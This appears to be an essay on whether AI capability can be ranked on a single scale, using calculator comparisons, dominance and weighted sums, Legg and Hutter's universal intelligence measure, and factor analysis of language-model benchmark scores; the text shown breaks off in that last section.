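# Whether AI Capability Fits on One Scale, and What Comparing AI to a Calculator Shows

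## The dispute and its terms

Researchers, companies and journalists rank artificial intelligence (AI) systems as more or less capable, and they often include people in the same ranking. This treats capability as a single quantity, like height. Critics answer that capability has many dimensions, and many critics cite the pocket calculator, which beats everyone at arithmetic although hardly anybody thinks it is intelligent. The example is less decisive than it looks, because writers on opposite sides use it.

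The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the calculator in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to distinguish narrow skill from general intelligence. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, he groups calculators with chess programs and bats, which interpret sonar better than people do. He wrote that more such specialists will be useful, but that the profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". Calculators also explain why he defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out that such a definition has to cover many domains, because machines have long outperformed people in single ones. Requiring great speed instead would not work,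 since very fast calculators have existed for decades.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly drew a different conclusion in a 2017 essay. He wrote that "your calculator is a genius in math" and concluded that intelligence has no single dimension along which a machine could pass us. Present-day sceptics use the example to argue that high scores do not show intelligence at all. An article from the University of Sydney (2026), for instance, compares faith in an AI system's exam results to the belief that a calculator understands mathematics. All of these are calculator comparisons, meaning arguments that draw a conclusion about AI in general from the fact that calculators beat people at arithmetic.

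The dispute involves two questions that people often treat as one. The scale question is whether many different skills fit on a single scale, which would give every system one number and so allow any two systems to be ranked. The narrowness question is whether a machine's success at particular tasks shows only that it is good at those tasks. The answers affect whether people track progress in AI with one rising number or many separate ones, whether "smarter than humans" means anything, and what a machine would have to do to earn that description.

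### Tasks, benchmarks and generality

A task is a kind of problem on which we can tell better performance from worse, such as adding two numbers, translating a letter, or finding a bug in a computer program. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems. The score records how a system did on those problems under the test conditions, and any conclusion beyond that is an inference.

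A narrow system performs one task or a small fixed set of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, is a standard example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in full view of its cameras could not submit a valid move. The term "narrow" has never implied weak performance, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom they quote, described narrow AI in 2005 as performing a specific function "at human levels or better".

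Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats range and level as two independent dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. A language model is awkward to classify because developers train it on one specific task, predicting the next word, but users can then give it an open-ended range of new tasks in ordinary words.

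People disagree over whether language models are general partly because they mean different things by the word. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that general AI arrived when machines started to have language. Joscha Bach, an early proponent of artificial general intelligence, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Bach's objection is about how a system acquired its abilities, and someone could accept it without denying any of those abilities.

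Range is also hard to count. A calculator that multiplies any two whole numbers of up to eight digits can solve about ten thousand trillion different problems, but we still call it narrow because we count them all as one task. The number of tasks a language model can do likewise depends on how finely we divide them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that generality is a matter of degree, with no sharp break between narrow and general. People are also narrow by some measures, since we cannot detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

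### Capability, intelligence and understanding

Capability is what a system can do. A calculator that reliably returns the right product can multiply, whether or not it understands multiplication. Many comparisons of AI to a calculator are about understanding. In *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*, Stephen Diehl grants that language models handle words very skilfully but denies that they comprehend any of them, just as a calculator does sums without grasping number theory. Someone could agree with him entirely and still expect language models to do most office work.

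The University of Sydney article mixes claims about capability and understanding. It argues that a language model's good score on the bar exam doesn't show that the model understands law or that it could counsel a nervous client. The claim about counselling concerns capability, and one could test it by watching the model with clients. The claim about understanding might still hold even if the clients were satisfied.

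Whether a system understands still matters in practice. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the podcast hosts introduce the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell by asking whether a language model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning. They add that the answer affects what we can trust such a system to do and how closely we must supervise it. If a system's method works only on familiar problems, it will fail on unfamiliar ones, and the flaw in its method will then show up as a missing capability. Mitchell thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and she proposes adapting those psychologists use on babies and animals.

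"Intelligence" overlaps in meaning with the other two words, and its definition is disputed. Mike Brock notes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy expert definitions and found no two that quite agreed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. On this definition, it is a sort of capability, and even very simple things can have a little of it. A sceptic who includes understanding in the definition will say that a calculator has no intelligence, though the two sides may agree about everything the calculator does. The scale question and the narrowness question are both primarily about capability, though much of the literature discusses them in terms of intelligence.

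### Combining the answers

A person's answer to one question doesn't settle the other, and an event in November 2026 prompted several combinations of answers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in a programming language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians have confirmed its steps with several checking programs.

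Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his argument that AI has now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, and that models still lagged in some other areas because they lacked knowledge and context, while "raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". Wang thus accepts both the single scale and the generality. He treats raw intelligence as one quantity that a system can apply in any field, and mathematics as showing how much of it the system has.

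Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that cars still cannot fully drive themselves, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in twenty hours of practice, and that robots cannot match an eight-year-old, "and let's not talk about cats" (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). LeCun denies that success in mathematics carries over to other things. Yet his examples run from teenager to child to cat, as if all three ranked on one scale and machines were still below the cat. It was a jibe on social media, and he could have made it without believing in such a scale, but sceptics often talk this way. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) rejects the claim of general intelligence without such a comparison. He argues that a generally intelligent system would not have needed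 a gifted mathematician to guide it for months.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that any single number for overall intelligence is arbitrary. They still think an AI system can have a broad range of abilities, and that an absurd mistake on one task does not show otherwise. In their view, present chatbots are more general than the classic narrow systems, though arguably still much narrower than people. Kelly also rejects a single scale of intelligence, but he thinks that no mind is general, including the human mind.

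### The ladder and its vertical axis

The ladder that Kelly denies is the usual picture of progress in AI, with narrow AI at the bottom, artificial general intelligence (AGI) above it, and superintelligence at the top. Writers often equate AGI with human-level AI, and a Google DeepMind research statement cited by Chilson and Schwitzgebel describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The idea of superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom described a system that climbs continuously from below the human baseline to that baseline, then to the combined intellect of humanity,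 and beyond.

The calculator fits badly on this ladder because it is superhuman at arithmetic but stands on the lowest rung. A system moves from the bottom to the middle mainly by doing more kinds of things, and from the middle to the top by doing them better, so the ladder combines two measurements that meet at the human level. Ben Goertzel, another early proponent of AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". A system also need not pass through a humanlike stage on the way up. The philosopher Susan Schneider, on whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build, expects AI systems that far exceed us at some things while still failing at others we find easy, an unevenness other writers call jaggedness.

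Forecasters turn the ladder into a graph, with time on the horizontal axis and intelligence on the vertical axis. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless intelligences can be ranked. But a ranking alone doesn't show whether growth is exponential. Suppose that four successive systems each rank above the one before. Scoring them 1, 2, 3, 4 produces a straight line and scoring them 1, 2, 4, 8 produces an exponential curve, yet both sets of scores fit the ranking equally well. Describing the shape of the curve requires a unit, so that equal steps stand for equal amounts, and saying that one system is twice as intelligent as another also requires a true zero.

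Brock makes the complaint about units against two well-known forecasts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, graded OpenAI's models from preschooler to smart high schooler and extended the line to AGI by 2027. School grades rank children, but nobody has shown that the distance from one grade to the next measures a quantity. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports Wang's warning about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The claim that a machine might be better than people in every field is clear and alarming, but the factor of a thousand likewise has no meaning without a unit.

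Some people defend such graphs as rough sketches. The forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* drew the reply that machines may go from worse than us at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, and that one line is good enough to show a change of that size. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the forecast being right and doesn't help us compare systems in the meantime.

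A forecaster can also plot something more definite than intelligence, such as programming ability. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quotes a version of Good's argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that never mentions intelligence. Chalmers supposes that people can build systems better at programming than themselves, that those systems can build still better programmers, and that various reasoning abilities rise together with programming ability. If so, the reasoning abilities will rise steeply unless something stops them. MIRI points out that Bostrom also called the one-dimensional picture inessential. He remarked that an IQ of 6,455 would tell us almost nothing about what an AI could do, since the AI might just be a set of tricks for solving IQ questions. One can therefore forecast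 an intelligence explosion without a single scale for intelligence, though Chalmers's version does need a measure of programming ability and evidence that the other abilities rise with it.

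## Ranking systems that have many different skills

### Animals that do not form a line

Kelly starts his case against a single scale of intelligence with animals. If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, we should be able to rank parrots, octopuses, horses and blue whales from least to most intelligent, but we have no scientific evidence of such an order. Zoologists have found remarkable differences in how animals think, so he rejects the idea that animals don't differ in intelligence. They might still share the same general intelligence beneath those differences, he says, but zoologists have only separate measures of many kinds of cognition, and none that would show it.

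Kelly's best-known example is the squirrel, which he says remembers the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. No person could do that, though squirrels are bad at most things people do well. He thinks the ladder of intelligence is left over from an older picture of evolution that ranked fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. Every species alive today comes from an equally long line of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as evolved as a human.

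The point about evolution is weaker than the point about squirrels, because cheetahs and tortoises have equally long ancestries and we can still rank them by speed. The lack of a known ranking of animals by cognition is a better argument, but future evidence might supply one. If animals that did well on one test of cognition also tended to do well on the others, a single number would summarise their scores fairly well.

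Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a stronger argument, because it would hold even if we had full test results for every animal and machine. They point out that to get one number for general intelligence, a researcher has to sort cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, score the system on each type, and combine the scores. One such model, Model X, might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but they argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Researchers could disagree about whether picking out objects in a cluttered room should count towards intelligence, and how much it should count against verbal puzzles. They could also disagree about whether a quick learner who knows little should score above a slow learner who knows a great deal. Test results can't settle these disagreements, because the disagreements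 are about how to combine the results.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also concede that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Changing the model therefore changes some comparisons but not others, and we can work out which.

### Dominance and weighted totals

One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. We can apply this test without deciding which tasks matter most, but it often gives no answer. If one system is better at chess and another is better at translation, neither dominates. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked, whereas a single scale ranks every pair.

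The usual way to turn separate scores into a single scale is a weighted sum. A researcher gives each task a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then multiplies each score by its task's weight and adds the results. An ordinary average is a weighted sum with equal weights.

The scores in this table are invented and run from 0 to 100. The last two columns show the totals under two sets of weights. In the final column, arithmetic has a weight of 0.8, and the other three tasks share the remaining 0.2 equally.

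| System | Arithmetic | Chess | Essays | Code | Total, equal weights | Total, arithmetic at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 80 |
| Adult | 40 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 57.3 |
| Model B | 80 | 40 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 77.3 |

Model B dominates both model A and the adult, so it outranks them under any positive weights. B's total minus A's is 20 times the weight of arithmetic, plus 20 times the weight of chess, plus 15 times the weight of essays, plus 25 times the weight of code. With positive weights, all four terms are positive, so the sum is too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model Y can change the size of B's lead but cannot remove it.

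The calculator doesn't dominate any other system, and none dominates it, because it has the best score in arithmetic and the worst in the other three tasks. Its rank depends entirely on the weights. With equal weights, it comes last with a score of 25. If arithmetic gains weight and the other tasks share the rest equally, the calculator overtakes the adult when arithmetic's weight reaches about 0.38, model A at about 0.54 and model B at about 0.77. The adult, who plays better chess than model A, overtakes it once chess counts for more than two thirds of the total.

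This holds for any finite list of tasks. If neither of two systems dominates the other and their scores are not identical, each is better at some task, and we can rank either one first by giving nearly all the weight to a task it does better. The choice of weights therefore matters only for pairs that dominance leaves unranked.

Weighted sums also depend on how examiners grade each task. Suppose a chess federation regrades the four players, so that model A's score rises from 20 to 25, the adult's from 30 to 90 and model B's from 40 to 95. The players stay in the same order, but with equal weights the adult now totals 52.5 and model A 51.25, so the adult has overtaken A although nobody's chess has changed. Model B still beats both, because dominance uses only the order within each task. Forecasters who draw intelligence as a rising curve face the same problem with units.

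Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider a more complicated formula, in which a system that is severely incompetent at an important task gets a low total even if it does extremely well elsewhere. The simplest version scores each system by its worst task. The calculator then gets 0, the adult 10, model A 20 and model B 40. This matches the common judgement that a calculator is not intelligent, but choosing this formula over an average is another decision that we can't make from the test results alone.

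Some rankings are still better than others. The calculator ranks above model B only if we give arithmetic more than two thirds of the total weight, however we divide the rest. Few people who wanted to measure general ability would do that. Suppose people disagree about the exact weights but agree that each of the four tasks should count for between 10 and 40 percent. Then B comes first and A second under every set of weights they allow, and only the order of the adult and the calculator remains open. Rough agreement about what matters can therefore settle most of a ranking, even when no single set of weights is correct. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the number 3.56 would be arbitrary, but that doesn't make every comparison based on such numbers arbitrary.

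### Better at every component skill

Kelly goes further and argues that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The computer scientist Ed Felten disagrees in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten treats it as an open question whether machine intelligence will always be a bundle of separate abilities, but he thinks the concept would have a meaning even if it were. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, and hitting accurately and with power. Every major-league centre fielder is still far better at the position than Felten, because each of them beats him at every one of those skills.

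Felten argues from dominance, and his logic is sound. Model B is better than the adult in the table at all four tasks, just as the professional is better than Felten at every baseball skill, so "better at these four tasks" has a clear meaning. His example doesn't help us compare two professionals when one throws better and the other hits with more power. Baseball clubs can make that comparison because the sport has a final score, which lets them weight each skill by how many runs it is worth. Nobody has identified a similar score for intelligence.

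A commenter on Felten's post said we know fairly well which skills make up centre fielding, but asked whether we know the skills that make up intelligence equally well. Dominance depends on which tasks are listed. If we add a fifth column to the table for folding laundry, where the adult scores 90 and model B scores 5, model B no longer dominates the adult, although its other scores haven't changed. Adding tasks can break dominance in this way, but it can't create dominance between two systems that each already lead on at least one task.

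Felten doesn't claim that machines dominate us yet. He expects a long period in which they are better at some aspects of intelligence and we are better at others, with machines gradually overtaking us in more and more dimensions. Kelly accepts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this to the industrial revolution. After two hundred years, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no one machine beats an average person at everything physical. Kelly's prediction could turn out to be correct, but it undermines his other claim, because we can't predict that no entity will do everything better without knowing what that would mean.

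#### Humans and chimpanzees

Others reply to Kelly's kind of argument by comparing species. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book warning about superintelligence, grants that a single number can't express intelligence. It also grants that greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater power and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But it argues that people far outclass chimpanzees even though a single number can't express animal intelligence either, and that AI could open up a similar gap over us.

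This argument can't rest on dominance. Daniel Reeves, who makes a similar argument in AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, says that an adult human isn't smarter than a chimpanzee in literally every way. Human superiority must then rest on one of two other grounds. Every reasonable set of weights may put humans far ahead, as every moderate set puts model B ahead of the calculator. Or we may be judging by results. People have been to the moon and irrigated deserts, and Reeves remarks that chimpanzees survive because humans let them.

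Judging by results is simpler because it replaces a list of skills with one outcome, the power to change the world. But that power belongs much more to humanity, with its accumulated tools and knowledge, than to any one person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that our success depends heavily on our surroundings, since almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. The chimpanzee comparison shows that one kind of creature can gain an overwhelming advantage over another without beating it at everything, even if there is no single scale of intelligence. It doesn't show whether machines will gain such an advantage over people.

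#### Human-level as the absence of deficits

Reeves also defines human-level AI without weighting different skills. By his definition, AI reaches AGI when we can no longer identify ways in which it is dumber, less capable or less agentic than humans. He doesn't think it matters much that the exact moment is hard to find. Nobody can name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee either, but at some point it happens.

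Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has used a similar standard. In February 2026, when he was still its chief executive, he defined AGI as a system that can "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that by October he was chairman and still required the full range of human cognition, together with original thought.

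Both definitions require a machine to match or beat people at everything on an open-ended list. They avoid arbitrary weights, but a single lasting weakness is enough to disqualify a machine. Model B would fail because of its bad laundry score, even if its other scores rose to 100. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped Reeves work out the argument, disagrees with him on this point. Easwaran expects that AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb to us, however skilled they become. He thinks AI will still be dangerous, but that the danger will look stranger than people imagine.

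The definitions also leave open whether the machine has to match an average adult, the best person at each task, or humanity as a whole. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises an argument against requiring universal mastery, which is that no individual can do every cognitive task. If a machine had to beat the best specialist in every field to count as having human-level intelligence, every human would fail the same test.

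Reeves partly gives up his definition when he discusses the risks. He concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than we are in very specific ways, but adds that at some point this stops mattering, which amounts to giving those skills a low weight. His warning about AI requires only that machines could acquire the power to reshape the world, and they could do that while still being worse than us at several skills.

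He quotes a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, against people who think that many dimensions rule out any comparison. Its mock argument is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because a machine might match a person in height, volume or weight, and that any future machine will be larger than people on some metrics and smaller on others. The joke works because cranes and cargo ships exceed us on all the measures of size we normally use. The parody answers the claim that comparison is meaningless as effectively as Felten's centre fielder example does. But it doesn't settle whether a machine can be better than a person at every kind of thinking, which is still disputed, whereas we already know that a machine can be taller, wider and heavier than a person all at once.

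### Weighting every possible task

All these arguments depend on somebody's choice of tasks. Counting every possible task equally would avoid favouritism, but it would also make it impossible to rank anything.

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the No Free Lunch theorem, which concerns methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. If every possible problem is given the same weight, any two methods do equally well on average, even if one is clever and the other foolish. Similar results hold for methods of prediction.

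Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. One program always guesses that the third digit will repeat the second, and another always guesses that it will differ. There are eight possible strings, and each of the four possible openings is followed by a 0 in one string and a 1 in another. Any program, however it guesses, is therefore right about exactly four of the eight strings.

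If we instead give the two most regular strings, 000 and 111, a weight of 0.2 each and the other six 0.1 each, the program that guesses a repeat scores 0.6 and the one that guesses a change scores 0.4. The first program is better only because we have assumed that regular strings matter more or occur more often. Equal weights produced a ranking in the earlier table because I had picked four tasks that people care about and left out countless others.

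Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to choose such weights on principle. In Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, the task is to measure any agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, and it also pays out rewards. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a slot machine. Their measure of intelligence is a weighted sum over all the environments that a computer could simulate:

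Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has about one in a million.

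Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it continues with 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so in effect they reward people who use Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter's weights do the same for machines. They also answer critics who cite the No Free Lunch theorem by pointing out that it assumes equal weights, which their measure does not use.

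The measure gives narrow systems low scores, as we would expect. Deep Blue gets a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight, and the machine does badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward and usually repeats the best one. A calculator should score badly for the same reason. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people. Much of the human brain processes information from the human senses and is therefore "quite specialised", so some learning algorithms might score higher than we do.

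No program can compute K exactly, which makes it hard to build a usable test, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The measure also gives the most weight to tiny puzzles and little to conversation and driving, which take long programs to describe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this problem with AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. You wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. A purpose-built driving system would be much safer, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

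#### The choice of reference machine

The weights also depend on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms the reference machine, because the same program can be longer in one language than in another. Translating between two machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, but ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, and the size of the change can differ between environments. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can therefore reverse the ranking of two agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if we switch only between simple machines.

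*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how bad the effect can be without such a restriction. For any fixed rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the same button, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule and gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program, so it carries most of the weight and obeying the rule counts as intelligent. Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of machine can bring any computable rule's score as close as we like to the maximum, and AIXI's as close as we like to the minimum.

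This is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model Y in mathematical form, except that the alternative is implausible, because a machine built to reward one button is as contrived as a test that gives arithmetic 99 percent of the marks. There is no agreed way to exclude contrived machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only machines that some standard machine can simulate with a short program, but points out that we would then have to choose the standard machine.

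Dominance also fails to rank agents over so wide a range of environments. Researchers once thought AIXI was special because no agent dominates it, a property called Pareto optimality. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent has this property if we consider all computable environments, because however foolishly an agent behaves, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour. The partial order therefore ranks no agent above any other. Model B ranks above the adult in the table only because the table leaves out the environments in which B's strengths would count against it.

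### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

The same problem underlies a public argument between LeCun and Hassabis in 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”*). He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which we play badly because we lack the memory to explore enough possible moves. He had made the same complaint in an earlier talk in Paris, where he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" (transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

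Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as No Free Lunch implies. But he argued that the human brain is general in the sense that its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any computation if it has the right program. Hassabis also found it amazing that creatures who evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

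LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, and say it would make little difference if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, shows how far humans can adapt to chess, yet ordinary computers now play far better than he does.

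Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet in one respect. A programmable calculator with enough extra memory could also carry out any computation, if somebody wrote the program. Unlike the calculator, a brain can learn the program for itself. But learners differ mainly in how much time, memory and data they need, and Hassabis's "given enough" sets those differences aside.

The reply from Goldfeder and colleagues has the opposite fault. If we count all possible problems equally, any finite system can solve almost none of them, so the calculator, the adult and model B would all score close to zero. The Carlsen example is more informative, but it concerns how well people do one task and gives little evidence of how many tasks they can learn. Someone who is poor at chess by a computer's standards can still learn to cook, read maps and argue in court.

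Goldfeder and colleagues also use No Free Lunch to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, including Legg and Hutter's. They argue that a system with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on a finite set of tasks, because energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. That would be true if every task needed its own share, but learning one task often helps with others. Someone who learns arithmetic, for example, finds both bookkeeping and physics easier. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives partial credit, most of it for simple environments, so it doesn't require an agent to do well everywhere.

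Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do, and could also fill gaps where we are incapable. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. The definition avoids the infinite list of tasks only by limiting it to important ones, so people who disagree about which tasks are important will disagree about which systems have reached the goal.

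## How well one number summarises language models' test scores

The choice of weights affects how two systems rank only if each beats the other at something. How often that happens among real AI systems is partly a question of fact. A single number loses little if models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, because most reasonable sets of weights then give nearly the same ranking. If success on one test is unrelated to success on another, the ranking depends on which tests the examiner chose.

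The correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no tendency to do so, and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. Suppose ten tests, all with the same spread of scores, correlate with one another at 0.7. If one examiner averages the first five tests and another averages the other five, their averages correlate at 0.92, even though they share no tests. If the tests correlate at only 0.1, the averages correlate at 0.36, and the examiners will often disagree about which model is better.

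### Spearman's common factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported a pattern of this kind in schoolchildren. Those who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He proposed that one general ability, which he called g, contributes to performance in every subject. Statisticians call g a common factor, a quantity that summarises how scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together.

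Later research has found the same pattern many times. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite reviews in which tests of mental ability correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. The general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores, so a single number leaves out at least half of that variation. Below this factor, psychologists distinguish about sixteen broad abilities, such as short-term memory and visual processing.

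Ilić and Gignac also cite evidence of a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer. This counts against Kelly's claim that zoologists have found no sign of a general intelligence underlying animals' many kinds of cognition. But it doesn't support the ladder of species that he rejects, because each factor describes differences among members of one species, such as dogs, and can't be used to rank dogs against deer.

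### From a table of scores to one number

Researchers look for a common factor in AI systems by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. They start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The scores in this example table are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 | 40 | 76 |
| D | 40 | 35 | 72 |
| E | 50 | 45 | 88 |
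| F | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| G | 70 | 50 | 84 |

The researcher first standardises the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Mathematics has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, so model G's 70 becomes 1.41. Its 84 in reading becomes 0.71. Every test now has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so a test can't count for more just because its examiners spread their marks widely.

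Next, the researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of tests and puts the results in a grid called the correlation matrix. Here mathematics and programming correlate at 0.8, and reading correlates with each of them at 0.6.

The third step is to find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. In the example, the weights are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.60 for programming and 0.54 for reading, which has a slightly lower weight because it correlates less strongly with the other two. Model G has the highest value at 1.65, followed by F with 1.27, E with 0.76, C with −1.65 and D with −2.02.

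The three standardised tests have a total variance of 3, and the first component has a variance of 2.34, or 78 percent of the total. If the tests had been uncorrelated, no weighted sum could have captured more than a third. Using one number loses the other 22 percent. Models E, F and G each dominate both C and D, and the component ranks them above C and D too. But none of the top three dominates another, and someone who sees only the component scores can't tell that E is the best reader.

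The method picks the weights that best preserve the differences between models, so the weights don't settle which tasks matter. A test of something vital will get a low weight if its scores don't rise and fall with those of the other tests.

Factor analysis is closely related to this method. It divides the variance in each test's scores into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test, which includes random error, and it builds factors only from the shared part. When there is a single factor, a test's loading is its correlation with that factor. A loading of 0.8 means that the factor accounts for 0.8 squared, or 64 percent, of the variance in that test's scores.

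The researcher also has to decide how many components or factors to keep. One common method, parallel analysis, generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real table. Random columns correlate slightly by chance, so even these tables have a first component larger than the others. The researcher keeps only the components of the real data that are larger than their random counterparts. With just five models and three tests, random numbers often produce a first component that accounts for well over half of the variance, so the invented example would be poor evidence of a common factor.

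The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, that share is 67 percent with three tests but 54 percent with twelve. Two studies may therefore differ by a few points only because they used different numbers of tests.

### Factor analyses of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind. It used scores from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, for 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023, including several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. It covered 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, among them school mathematics, summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, a little more than people's scores on different mental tests do.

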